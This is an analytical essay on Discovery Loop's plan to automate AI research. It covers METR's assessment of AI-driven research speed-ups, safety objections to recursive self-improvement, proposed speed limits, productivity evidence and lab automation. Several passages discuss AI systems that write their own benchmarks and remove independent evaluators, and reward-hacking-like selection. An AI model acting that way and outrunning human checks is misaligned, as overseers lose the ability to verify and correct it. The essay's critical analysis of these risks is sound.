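Brinsa notes that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR's team also used evidence besides the benchmarks to reach its overall judgment, and was not unanimous. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had also been through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

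METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have improved its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. AI would then have raised that to twice the old rate, a speed-up of about 1.7 times.

Staff gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures could both be right, though. By Amdahl's law, if staff did about 55% of the research cycle 12 times faster and the rest didn't change, the whole cycle would be about twice as fast.

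Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, though a company also benefits from keeping such details from its rivals. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

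The assessment is decent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker evidence of recursive self-improvement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though staff described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, a finding Lorica (2026) singles out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research overall, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have reached that limit.

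Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for how much AI accelerates progress. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa writes that the company was less sure in a private version of its risk report, where its central estimate was just under a doubling and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version.

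METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". So it did not concede that it had already met the threshold in the summer.

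### What the rivals are trying to do

Recursive Superintelligence has the plan most like Discovery Loop's. *Recursive Superintelligence*, a post by GV, one of the company's lead investors, describes systems that will identify their own limitations, write their own benchmarks and rewrite their own code. The company wants to start with the science of AI and then move on to medicines, batteries and fusion. GV is Alphabet's venture capital arm, so Alphabet has money in both companies.

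Recursive aims to go further in removing people from the process. A system that writes its own benchmarks needs less human help, but it loses the independent evaluator that checks the loop's results. Dean has not described a plan for such a system.

OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing the same goal with far greater resources. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement, Axios reported. Anthropic says Claude already contributes to the development of stronger AI systems, and that before long it might do almost all the work of AI researchers and engineers. The company is working towards this even as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for a law to limit it.

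A team of 43 will find it hard to beat these companies at their own work. If agents made each person 12 times as productive, the team would do the work of 516 people, but Anthropic's much larger staff would get the same boost, and probably earlier, because employees of a leading laboratory can use its newest model before outsiders. And if compute is what limits research, the company with the most chips has the advantage.

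Discovery Loop has some freedoms that the larger companies lack. It has no chatbot to keep running, so it can use nearly all of its compute for experiments. It can design its software for agents from the start, which suits founders who spent decades building distributed systems. It can also try methods that a large laboratory wouldn't interrupt work on its next model to test. But Recursive has most of these freedoms too. Discovery Loop's most realistic opportunity may be to build a research system that other companies want to use, including those that would rather not send their work to OpenAI or Anthropic.

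### The safety objection

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the automation of AI research. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, John Schulman. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
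2. Automation might make AI's capabilities grow much faster.
3. People's ability to understand and control the systems might not keep up.
4. Companies and countries are under heavy pressure not to slow down alone.
5. The world therefore needs tools for slowing everyone down together, and it doesn't have them.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow the race.

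The argument applies to Discovery Loop because the company is starting with the activity that worries the signatories. It is also one more competitor that any future agreement would have to include. A company with 43 people and no published model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe soon, but its methods could spread to larger companies, most easily to Google, its partner.

The belief that automation is near looks stronger after METR's assessment than it did in July, though Axios pointed out in August that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing. How much automation would speed up research is more doubtful, given the limits described by Amdahl's law and the table above. But the sceptic's case depends on those limits holding firmly, and METR found no sign that they would stop progress within a year.

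Most of the disagreement is about whether safety work can keep up with capabilities. An automated loop needs a score, and researchers have plenty of scores for whether a model can write code or solve equations, but no comparably good one for whether it would behave well once it had real power and nobody was checking. Loops like Discovery Loop's may therefore speed up capabilities more than safety, even if their owners care about both equally.

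The usual reply is that AI can also help with safety. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". But Eli Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, don't think researchers are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. They think it will take many years of slower progress.

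### Amodei's proposals and their critics

Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. In November he outlined legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments
- outside testing and auditing
- independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
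- government power to pace the most advanced development, including by blocking risky training.

The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would have the same effect as the fixed-length training run in the table above. Each generation would take at least two or three months, however quickly AI did the research, and people would have that time to examine the new model.

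The rule seems to suit companies that release large models one at a time. Discovery Loop plans to improve its systems through thousands of small experiments, and it might never produce a model obviously much stronger than the one before. A workable rule would have to measure total change over some months.

Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow some of these ideas. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland's group estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research and other companies' work would continue. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable,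 because people would lose the benefits of AI and authoritarian states might build it first.

Others doubt that the companies should make these decisions at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Amodei answers that a leading company can pull the industry towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that staying in the lead also pushes rivals to go faster. Both effects are probably real. The six-week delay is some evidence for Amodei's view, though it would be stronger if a competitor had matched the delay.

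Dean mentioned neither safety nor recursive self-improvement when he announced the seed round. The company's closest reply to these concerns is its stated aim of bringing the benefits of science to the world much faster, which matters because people die of diseases that faster research might cure. Amodei and most of the letter's signatories want those benefits too, but they worry about the order in which things happen, and Discovery Loop has chosen to automate AI research before medicine. Its status as a public benefit corporation would let the directors put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require it.

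### Which state laws would apply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

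New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also has a $500 million revenue threshold. Developers above it must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Discovery Loop has reported no revenue, and money from selling shares doesn't count. Alphabet's revenue would count under California's law only if Alphabet controlled the company, which seems unlikely because it is one investor among many. So the duty to publish a safety framework almost certainly doesn't apply to Discovery Loop in either state.

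If Discovery Loop trained a model above California's compute threshold, it would still have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect employees who warn of serious dangers and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It would also have to publish basic information about the model when releasing it to others. A company that is its own first customer could use a powerful model for a long time before it had to publish that information.

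Discovery Loop hasn't disclosed how much compute it has used on any one model. If it rented 10,000 chips that each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, it would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days, which would cost about $83 million at $3 per chip-hour. The company could afford that, but its thousands of smaller experiments wouldn't count together toward the threshold if each trained a separate model.

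Ordinary liability for causing harm has no revenue or compute threshold. Amodei wants any federal law to leave it in place, and Mowshowitz agrees, though both think liability isn't enough by itself.

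## What Discovery Loop says it has done so far

Nearly everything public about Discovery Loop's own work comes from Dean's talk at Stanford, which Stanford HAI's *Confronting Our AI Future* (2026) dates to 28 October, and his announcement of 2 December. By then the company had released no paper, benchmark result or model and had named no customer, so outsiders have only the company's own account of its progress.

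### The company's own software

Dean wrote that the company built four pieces of software within days of its launch:

- The version control system records every change to the code, so that anyone can see who changed what and return to an earlier version. It can also tie each result to the exact code that produced it. Most programmers use Git, which suits people who make a few changes a day. A thousand agents that each proposed a change every ten minutes would make 144,000 a day, many of them to the same files.
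- The distributed file system stores data across many machines, as the Google File System did. Many experiments may read the same training data at once, and they save copies of partly trained models in case of a crash. If 1,000 experiments each saved a 10-gigabyte copy every hour, they would write 240 terabytes a day.
- The cluster scheduler decides which experiment runs on which machines, and when. It can fit short tests into the gaps between long training runs. On 10,000 chips at $3 an hour, keeping the chips busy 90% of the time instead of 80% would be worth about $26 million a year.
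- The coding harness is the software around an AI model that turns it into an agent. It gives the model instructions, files and tools, runs the commands the model asks for and returns the results. Dean describes this one as "organized around collaboration". It is probably the internal agent framework he presented at Stanford, which DeepTech says lets researchers and AI work together.

Discovery Loop could have used free or rented versions of most of this, and its supplier, Google Cloud, sells storage and scheduling. The best reason to build its own is that agents can then edit it. If experiments keep waiting for data, an agent can rewrite part of the file system and measure whether the waits get shorter. With a rented service, the agent could only adjust the settings. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) counts this kind of work as recursive self-improvement in the broad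 sense, which includes an AI improving the training pipeline and the system that runs the model, if this leads to a better successor.

The drawback is that a young company has to maintain all of it. Users have had years to find the rare faults in widely used systems, and a file system that occasionally corrupts data could spoil thousands of experiments before anyone noticed.

The founders could plausibly have had working versions within days, since they had built such systems before and agents now write code quickly. But a working version may be far from one that can handle thousands of experiments. Dean did not say how many machines the software manages, how often it fails or whether the team started from open-source code. Outsiders could judge the software if they had those details or the code itself.

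### What 5,000 loops could mean

In his announcement, Dean reported more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, with agents working on the company's models and infrastructure and on "subproblems for future directions". He did not define a loop or say how many led to improvements.

A loop could be a single experiment or a long run containing hundreds. If each of the 5,000 loops was one five-minute experiment on one chip, like those in Karpathy's autoresearch, together they would have cost about $1,250 at $3 per chip-hour. If each was a two-day run like Karpathy's, they would have tested about 3.5 million changes and cost about $720,000. Some may have been larger still, since 张 reported that Dean said in July that agents can work on certain problems for days or even weeks.

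In the Stanford talk, Dean said about 20 loops were running, according to DeepTech, mainly to find ways to speed up experiments and to help the system learn from earlier ones. If 20 had been running at all times from the launch to 2 December, each would have had to last 11 hours on average for the total to reach 5,000. Or Dean may have used "loop" to mean a continuing project in the Stanford talk and a single turn of the loop in December, which would make about 250 turns per project.

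Even 5,000 full experiments would not be remarkable for this team, since Zoph and Le's architecture search had already run 12,800 by 2016. Those experiments were simpler than the ones an agent can run by rewriting any part of a program, but large numbers of experiments were possible long before today's agents.

A more useful figure would be the total gain on a fixed measure, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard. Discovery Loop could also enter a public contest like the NanoGPT Speedrun, as Recursive Superintelligence did, and release the code so others could rerun it.

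### Why most apparent improvements could be false

Even if the company published the number of loops that found an improvement, that number could be badly misleading. For example, suppose each of the 5,000 loops tries one change and 100 of the changes truly help, a 2% rate close to what DeepScientist achieved. Suppose also that the test detects 80% of the changes that help, but wrongly passes 5% of the rest because of random variation.

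| Stage | Changes that help | Changes that don't | Share of false improvements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tried | 100 | 4,900 | |
| Pass the first test | 80 | 245 | 75% |
| Pass a repeat of the test | 64 | 12 | 16% |
| Pass a second repeat | 51 | 1 | 1% |

The company would see 325 apparent improvements after the first test, and three in four would be false. This would happen even though the test isn't especially bad, because there are so many useless changes that 5% of them outnumber 80% of the useful ones. If 500 of the 5,000 changes helped, the first test would pass 400 real improvements and 225 false ones, so only 36% would be false. The problem therefore tends to get worse as a system becomes well tuned and real improvements become rarer.

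Repeating the test adds just 6.5% to the number of experiments, because only the 325 apparent improvements need it. But each repeat also discards a fifth of the real improvements. Running each candidate several times and averaging the scores would reduce both kinds of error, though it would require more experiments.

Repeating the tests filters out only the false improvements that passed by chance. If 45 of the 245 false improvements passed because of a quirk in the test data, they would pass every time. After one repeat, the company would have 64 real improvements and about 55 false ones, so nearly half of the total would be false.

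The remedy is a held-out test, which uses data or tasks that played no part in choosing the changes. A change that exploits a quirk of the old data will usually fail on the new data. But if the loop uses the new scores to choose changes for thousands of rounds, it will start to pick changes that exploit quirks of that data too, so developers need to reserve some tests for occasional use. Dean has not said whether Discovery Loop repeats its tests or holds any back.

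### Experiments at the scale of larger organizations

Dean wrote that the company runs experiments at a scale "on par with much larger organizations". He did not name the organizations or say whether he meant the number of experiments or the compute they use. Most university computer science departments are much larger than a company of 43 people, and so is OpenAI. The claim is easy to believe if he meant university departments but very hard to believe if he meant organizations like OpenAI, unless he was comparing compute per person or the number of small experiments.

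On stage in August, Dean said cloud computing gives small companies access to world-class computing resources and that a small team avoids the coordination overhead of a large one, according to Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026). If so, Discovery Loop can buy large-scale computing with its $1.2 billion, and how much it can get depends mostly on its budget.

Chip-hours per month and the size of the largest single experiment would settle the matter. The second figure is necessary because one experiment on a thousand chips is much harder to run than a thousand single-chip experiments, even though both use the same amount of compute. In the large experiment, the chips have to exchange data constantly, and one failure can stop them all.

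### Ten times as productive

The boldest claim is that, "based on various metrics", the company is "at least 10x as productive per person as what we have seen elsewhere". "Elsewhere" presumably means mainly Google, where the founders spent much of their careers. Dean did not name the metrics, and productivity can be measured in many ways. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five.

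Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but not necessarily increased it eightfold. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

Measuring time saved can also produce very high numbers. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 times. The researcher who did the analysis considered these figures a soft upper limit and thought the true productivity gain was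 substantially lower. One reason is that the hours counted as saved include many that nobody would have spent without AI.

Discovery Loop also differs from Google in ways unrelated to AI. It has no products to maintain and no old code to work around, and it chose its staff from thousands of applicants. A programmer who moved there from Google might well produce several times as much new code with the same tools. Some of that advantage would disappear once the company had customers.

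At Stanford five weeks before the announcement, Dean had described a long-term goal of making experts in a field 20 to 50 times as productive. DeepTech noted that this hasn't been tested. The December figure is for the company's own staff, so it doesn't show that Discovery Loop is halfway to making experts across a field 20 times as productive.

### What trials of programmers have found

Researchers can measure AI's effect more reliably by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without it. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had saved them time, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

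That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have improved so much. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February, from more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited | −4% | −15% to +9% |

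An 18% cut in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast, and even a 38% cut makes them only 1.6 times as fast. Being ten times as fast would require a 90% cut. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for individuals who gained much more than the average, and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most.

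But METR considers these results very weak evidence and probably an underestimate. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20, so the study missed some tasks on which a tenfold gain was possible. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

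Other trials have mostly found moderate gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites one trial in which programmers finished a set task 55.8% faster with AI, and another, with 4,867 developers at several companies, in which productivity rose 26% on average. The gains in the larger trial went mainly to junior developers, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites more recent work in which experienced developers gained most. These trials generally tested older tools than the agents Discovery Loop can use, so they don't rule out a much larger gain today.

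They do give a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes self-reports as the most common evidence on the subject, and Wittig found that self-reports show benefits more often than objective measurements do.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The survey is not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, but those two cases are the closest thing available to a check on claims like Dean's.

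Discovery Loop's figure may come from data rather than impressions, since Dean mentions metrics. If it comes from a staff survey, its reliability would depend on how the survey was done. METR (2026) concluded in May that a survey of Anthropic's staff was little evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the company framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party instead survey or interview a company's employees, managers or leaders.

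A tenfold gain is plausible for some kinds of coding but would be extraordinary for useful research. The most direct test, which no one has yet run, would be to give Discovery Loop and another experienced team the same problem and compute, and count the hours of human work each needed to reach the same verified result.

### Early results shown to companies

Dean also wrote that Discovery Loop had started to share "some early results with a small group of companies" that were excited about what it was building. He did not name the companies, describe the results or say whether any of them had tried or paid for the system. Their excitement is weak evidence, because Discovery Loop presumably chose companies that were already interested.

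A company could provide much better evidence by running the system on a problem of its own, such as reducing the cost of software it uses every day, and publishing the cost before and after. It would also need to report what it paid for the work and how many other problems the system failed to solve.

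## From machine learning to medicine, materials and energy

After machine learning, Discovery Loop wants to work on the Grand Challenges, fourteen engineering goals that the US National Academy of Engineering published in 2008. They include affordable solar power, energy from fusion, clean water, better medicines, secure computer networks and the prevention of nuclear terrorism. Dean was interested in them before the company existed. *AI and Science at Google* (Dean, 2024), a set of slides for a US government advisory committee, lists all fourteen.

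In his launch thread, he made a fairly modest promise about the fourteen challenges. In Jacobs and Dean, he wrote that the approach could help with "important subproblems" in nearly all of them. Discovery Loop sounds more ambitious on its home page, describing systems "capable of taking on" the challenges themselves.

Dean hasn't defined "subproblem", but the company says its method suits loops with measurable outcomes, so he presumably means a piece of a challenge that has something to vary and a way to measure whether the change helped. For clean water, an example would be finding a filter that lets more water through at the same pressure. Persuading a city to replace its old pipes might do more good, but it would not qualify.

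The Chinese business news site Yicai (2026) reported in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* that Discovery Loop plans to move first into chip design, biology, drug discovery and materials. Chip design is probably the easiest next step, although it is not one of the fourteen challenges. Engineers already test chips thoroughly in software, because a mistake in a finished chip can cause months of delay and cost millions of dollars.

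### Better medicines, taken apart

Suppose the aim is a protein drug that blocks a molecule involved in a disease.

| Piece of the problem | What a computer can test | What needs a laboratory or patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the molecule to block | Whether existing genetic data link it to the disease | Whether blocking it helps anyone |
| Design a protein that binds to it | The predicted shape and fit | Whether the real protein binds |
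| Avoid side effects | The predicted fit with other known proteins | What the drug does in a living body |
| Manufacture it | The predicted stability | Whether cells make enough of it and it survives storage |
| Prove that it works | How many patients a trial needs | Whether the patients get better |

An automated loop could work on everything in the middle column today, but the right-hand column takes most of the time and money. Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, but the company reached its first clinical trials only in 2026 and has no approved drug, according to FutureSearch's *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Should Automate Chip Design First*.

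The largest gain might come from choosing better targets. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the success rate, each approved drug would require about five candidates in trials instead of ten, which would be worth far more than quicker planning. But a loop would have trouble learning to do this, because it would take years to find out whether each choice was right.

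### What changes when an experiment is physical

In August, Dean imagined cutting a cycle of experiments from a week to an hour while thousands ran in parallel, DeepTech reported. That is realistic for many experiments in software but often not in biology, where even a yeast cell takes about 90 minutes to divide. DeepTech also cited a Google DeepMind team, which wrote in July that AI was making hypotheses easier to produce, but cells still needed time to grow and chemicals time to react.

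Physical experiments also cost more. A five-minute training run on one chip costs about 25 cents at $3 an hour, while making and testing one protein might cost $200. If one attempt in 50 produces a useful change, each success would cost $12.50 in training runs or $10,000 in protein tests. An automated loop therefore has to choose physical experiments much more carefully.

The results are harder to interpret too. A programmer can rerun code on the same data and get nearly the same result, but in a laboratory, humidity or an impurity in one bottle can change the outcome. If a protein doesn't bind, the design may be bad, or the cells that made the protein may not have folded it properly.

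A faulty recipe can also start a fire or release a toxic gas, whereas a faulty program usually just crashes. A laboratory therefore has to restrict the chemicals and temperatures an agent may choose, and have people approve unusual requests. Experiments on animals or patients require outside permission, which more compute will not speed up much.

The hardest problem is often the lack of a fast, reliable evaluator. An instrument can measure a solar cell's efficiency in minutes, but durability is harder to test because manufacturers commonly guarantee panels for 25 years. Engineers age the cells faster with heat, damp and bright light, but these tests only roughly match real weather. A loop that tried thousands of materials could select cells that pass the tests but fail on a roof. This would have the same effect as reward hacking, even if no agent had tried to exploit the tests.

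*AI aided Scientific Discovery* (2024) predicts that automated loops will help most where researchers can measure both how well a model predicts and how useful new data is. By that standard, for Discovery Loop, a solar cell's efficiency would be a much better goal than its lifetime.

### How robots and simulation alter the timetable

Suppose one round of experiments takes two weeks of planning and eight weeks in the laboratory, or 70 days. If AI makes the planning 14 times as fast, cutting it to one day, the round still takes 57 days, which is only 19% shorter.

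Robots can shorten the laboratory work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Automating Scientific Discovery* describes self-driving laboratories, which use robots and AI to automate experiments and already exist on a small scale. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has robotic laboratories that work around the clock.

Simulation can reduce the number of laboratory rounds if it rejects most of the bad candidates in advance, because each round then starts with better ones. In the illustration below, a project first needs six rounds of 56 laboratory days each. Cells need 30 of those days to grow, and the other 26 are spent handling samples and waiting for staff. Robots cut the 26 days to six, and simulation then halves the number of rounds.

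| Method | Days per round | Rounds | Days in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do everything | 70 | 6 | 420 |
| AI does the planning | 57 | 6 | 342 |
| Robots also handle the samples | 37 | 6 | 222 |
| Simulation also rejects bad candidates | 37 | 3 | 111 |

The project becomes almost four times as fast. Most of that gain comes from the robots and the simulation, so a company that automated only the planning would miss it. Each round still includes 30 days of growth, so any further large gain would have to come from running fewer rounds or choosing a shorter experiment.

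Both assumptions may be too optimistic. A robot built to pipette liquids can't handle sticky powders, and people still repair the machines. *Position* (2025) argues that a substantial gap separates what AI can reason about from what machines can reliably do in a real laboratory, and proposes designing the AI and the machines together.

Simulations mislead because they simplify. A standard calculation in materials science treats a crystal as perfect and at absolute zero, but a chemist makes the material in a hot furnace from impure powders. Searching more candidates can make this worse, because the top scores tend to be ones that the simulation's errors have inflated. Correcting the simulation requires physical tests of some candidates, so a loop still depends on laboratory data even when most of its experiments run in software.

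### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The best-known attempt to put a materials laboratory into such a loop is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Szymanski and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2023. Simulations had predicted that certain compounds would be stable, and the A-Lab tried to make them:

1. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and the temperature.
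2. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace and ground up the product.
3. An instrument fired X-rays at the sample. The pattern they make depends on how the atoms are arranged.
4. Software compared that pattern with the one it expected from the simulated compound.
5. If the sample contained too little of the target, another program suggested a new recipe.

In 17 days of continuous work, the A-Lab reportedly made 41 of its 58 target compounds. Szymanski and colleagues presented the compounds as new.

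Chemists soon disputed this. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The simulations had assumed that each element in a compound occupies its own fixed positions. Leeman and colleagues thought that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the robots had probably made a known material in which different elements share the same positions. *Nature* later published a correction to the 2023 paper.

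The robots worked, and running a chemistry laboratory for 17 days with little human help was a real achievement. The weak point was the evaluator, which compared each sample with a pattern calculated from the simulated structure, so it couldn't reliably detect that the structure itself was wrong. Specialists found the problem by looking at the data. The A-Lab's software is now three years old, and today's models might well catch such an error, but someone would still have to think to check for it.

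### Proteins designed by a general-purpose model

The strongest recent evidence for Dean's hope that one model can work in many fields is OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026. OpenAI's general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code, a task previously left to specialized biology models. For one target, the model first proposed how two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes that would allow that fit, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

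The protein company Onava then made 322 of the designs and tested them against five targets. Only 35, or 10.9%, bound, even though specialized models had selected the candidates for testing. Specialized models had also supplied the amino acid sequences, the chains of building blocks that fold into the designed shapes.

The successes were also uneven. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for one target and one for another. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each, the success rates were 28% and 1.6%. At those rates, a laboratory would have to test about 10 designs for the easy target and about 190 for the hard one to have a 95% chance of at least one success on each.

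凤凰网科技 compares the 10.9% with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model. In a computer test of designing a protein around a given fragment, however, OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%. These figures don't show that the computer test misled OpenAI, because the laboratory designs came from GPT-6.2, which scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that test, and the two laboratory rates come from separate experiments.

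Onava had much more success with redesigned antibodies. GPT-6.2 rewrote parts of proteins that already worked, and 128 of 182 new versions of six small antibodies (70%) bound to their target. In a separate test of 272 fragments from five antibody drugs, 66% still bound. Discovery Loop would probably also do better at first by improving existing proteins than by inventing new ones.

None of these proteins is a medicine yet. As oaoage notes, binding is one stage, and tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. But a success rate of 11% is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs, and a general-purpose model could not do this kind of work well a few years ago.

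### Anthropic's search and the backlog of untested ideas

AI can also make discoveries in data that laboratories have already collected. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence against viruses that scientists adapted for editing genes. Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that nobody yet knew what the system did. The agents could search quickly because the DNA sequences already existed, but finding out what the enzymes do requires experiments.

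Credit for the discovery is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Hunt that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

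If Mestre is right that the findings match, the pattern is more likely to be real because two groups have seen it, but the case is weaker evidence that agents can find what people have missed. Anthropic could settle part of the argument by publishing the instructions it gave the agents and a full record of their search. Discovery Loop will face the same question if it works with outside scientists, so it would be wise to keep such records from the start.

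More discoveries in databases will also give laboratories more to test, so the bottleneck may move from finding ideas to checking them. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the supply from ten to fifteen, 60 untested ideas will accumulate in a year. A backlog does no harm if the laboratory tests the best ideas first, so AI that ranks ideas well might be more useful than AI that produces more of them.

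### Companies with their own laboratories

Some of Discovery Loop's competitors chose to own laboratories from the start. gentic.news' *AI Science Startup Periodic Labs in Talks for $7B Valuation Round* describes Periodic Labs as a startup founded in 2025 by people from OpenAI and DeepMind. One founder, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, worked on GNoME, DeepMind's system for predicting stable crystals. Periodic is building laboratories where robots make and test materials, and its early goals include better superconductors, which carry electricity without loss.

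Lila Sciences, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is building what it calls AI Science Factories for biology, chemistry and materials. The venture firm Flagship Pioneering, which also founded the vaccine maker Moderna, started the company in 2023. By October 2025 Lila had raised about $550 million.

In December, Dean described only software and mentioned no physical laboratory. Jacobs and Rosenberg expect the company to turn to "the physical world" later but don't say how it will get access to a laboratory. It could build one, work with companies that have one, or pay for tests, as OpenAI did with Onava.

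Paying outside laboratories for tests makes sense at first. If a laboratory costs $40 million a year to run and an outside test costs $200, owning the laboratory is cheaper only if the company runs more than 200,000 tests a year, or about 550 a day. A company that tries several fields can also stop buying tests in one that disappoints, whereas a protein laboratory it owned would be of little use for work on solar cells.

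But the owner of a laboratory gets its results sooner and sees all the failures. Researchers seldom publish these, and a model needs them to learn what doesn't work. The owner can also redesign the equipment for AI, much as Discovery Loop rebuilt its software for agents. Periodic and Lila are gathering such data now, while Discovery Loop is learning to run computing experiments. If a shortage of physical data turns out to be what limits progress, Discovery Loop will start well behind them, however good its agents are.

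### Whether one method can serve every field

Dean argues for a general system because a person can reach doctoral level in only a few subjects, while a model could do so in many and combine knowledge from them. Kohli (2026), who leads scientific research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar case from experience, citing AI advances in biology, materials science and mathematics. The software that schedules experiments, records results and chooses the next attempt also needs little change from one subject to another. OpenAI's protein designs support the case for a general system, since a general-purpose model did much of the work.

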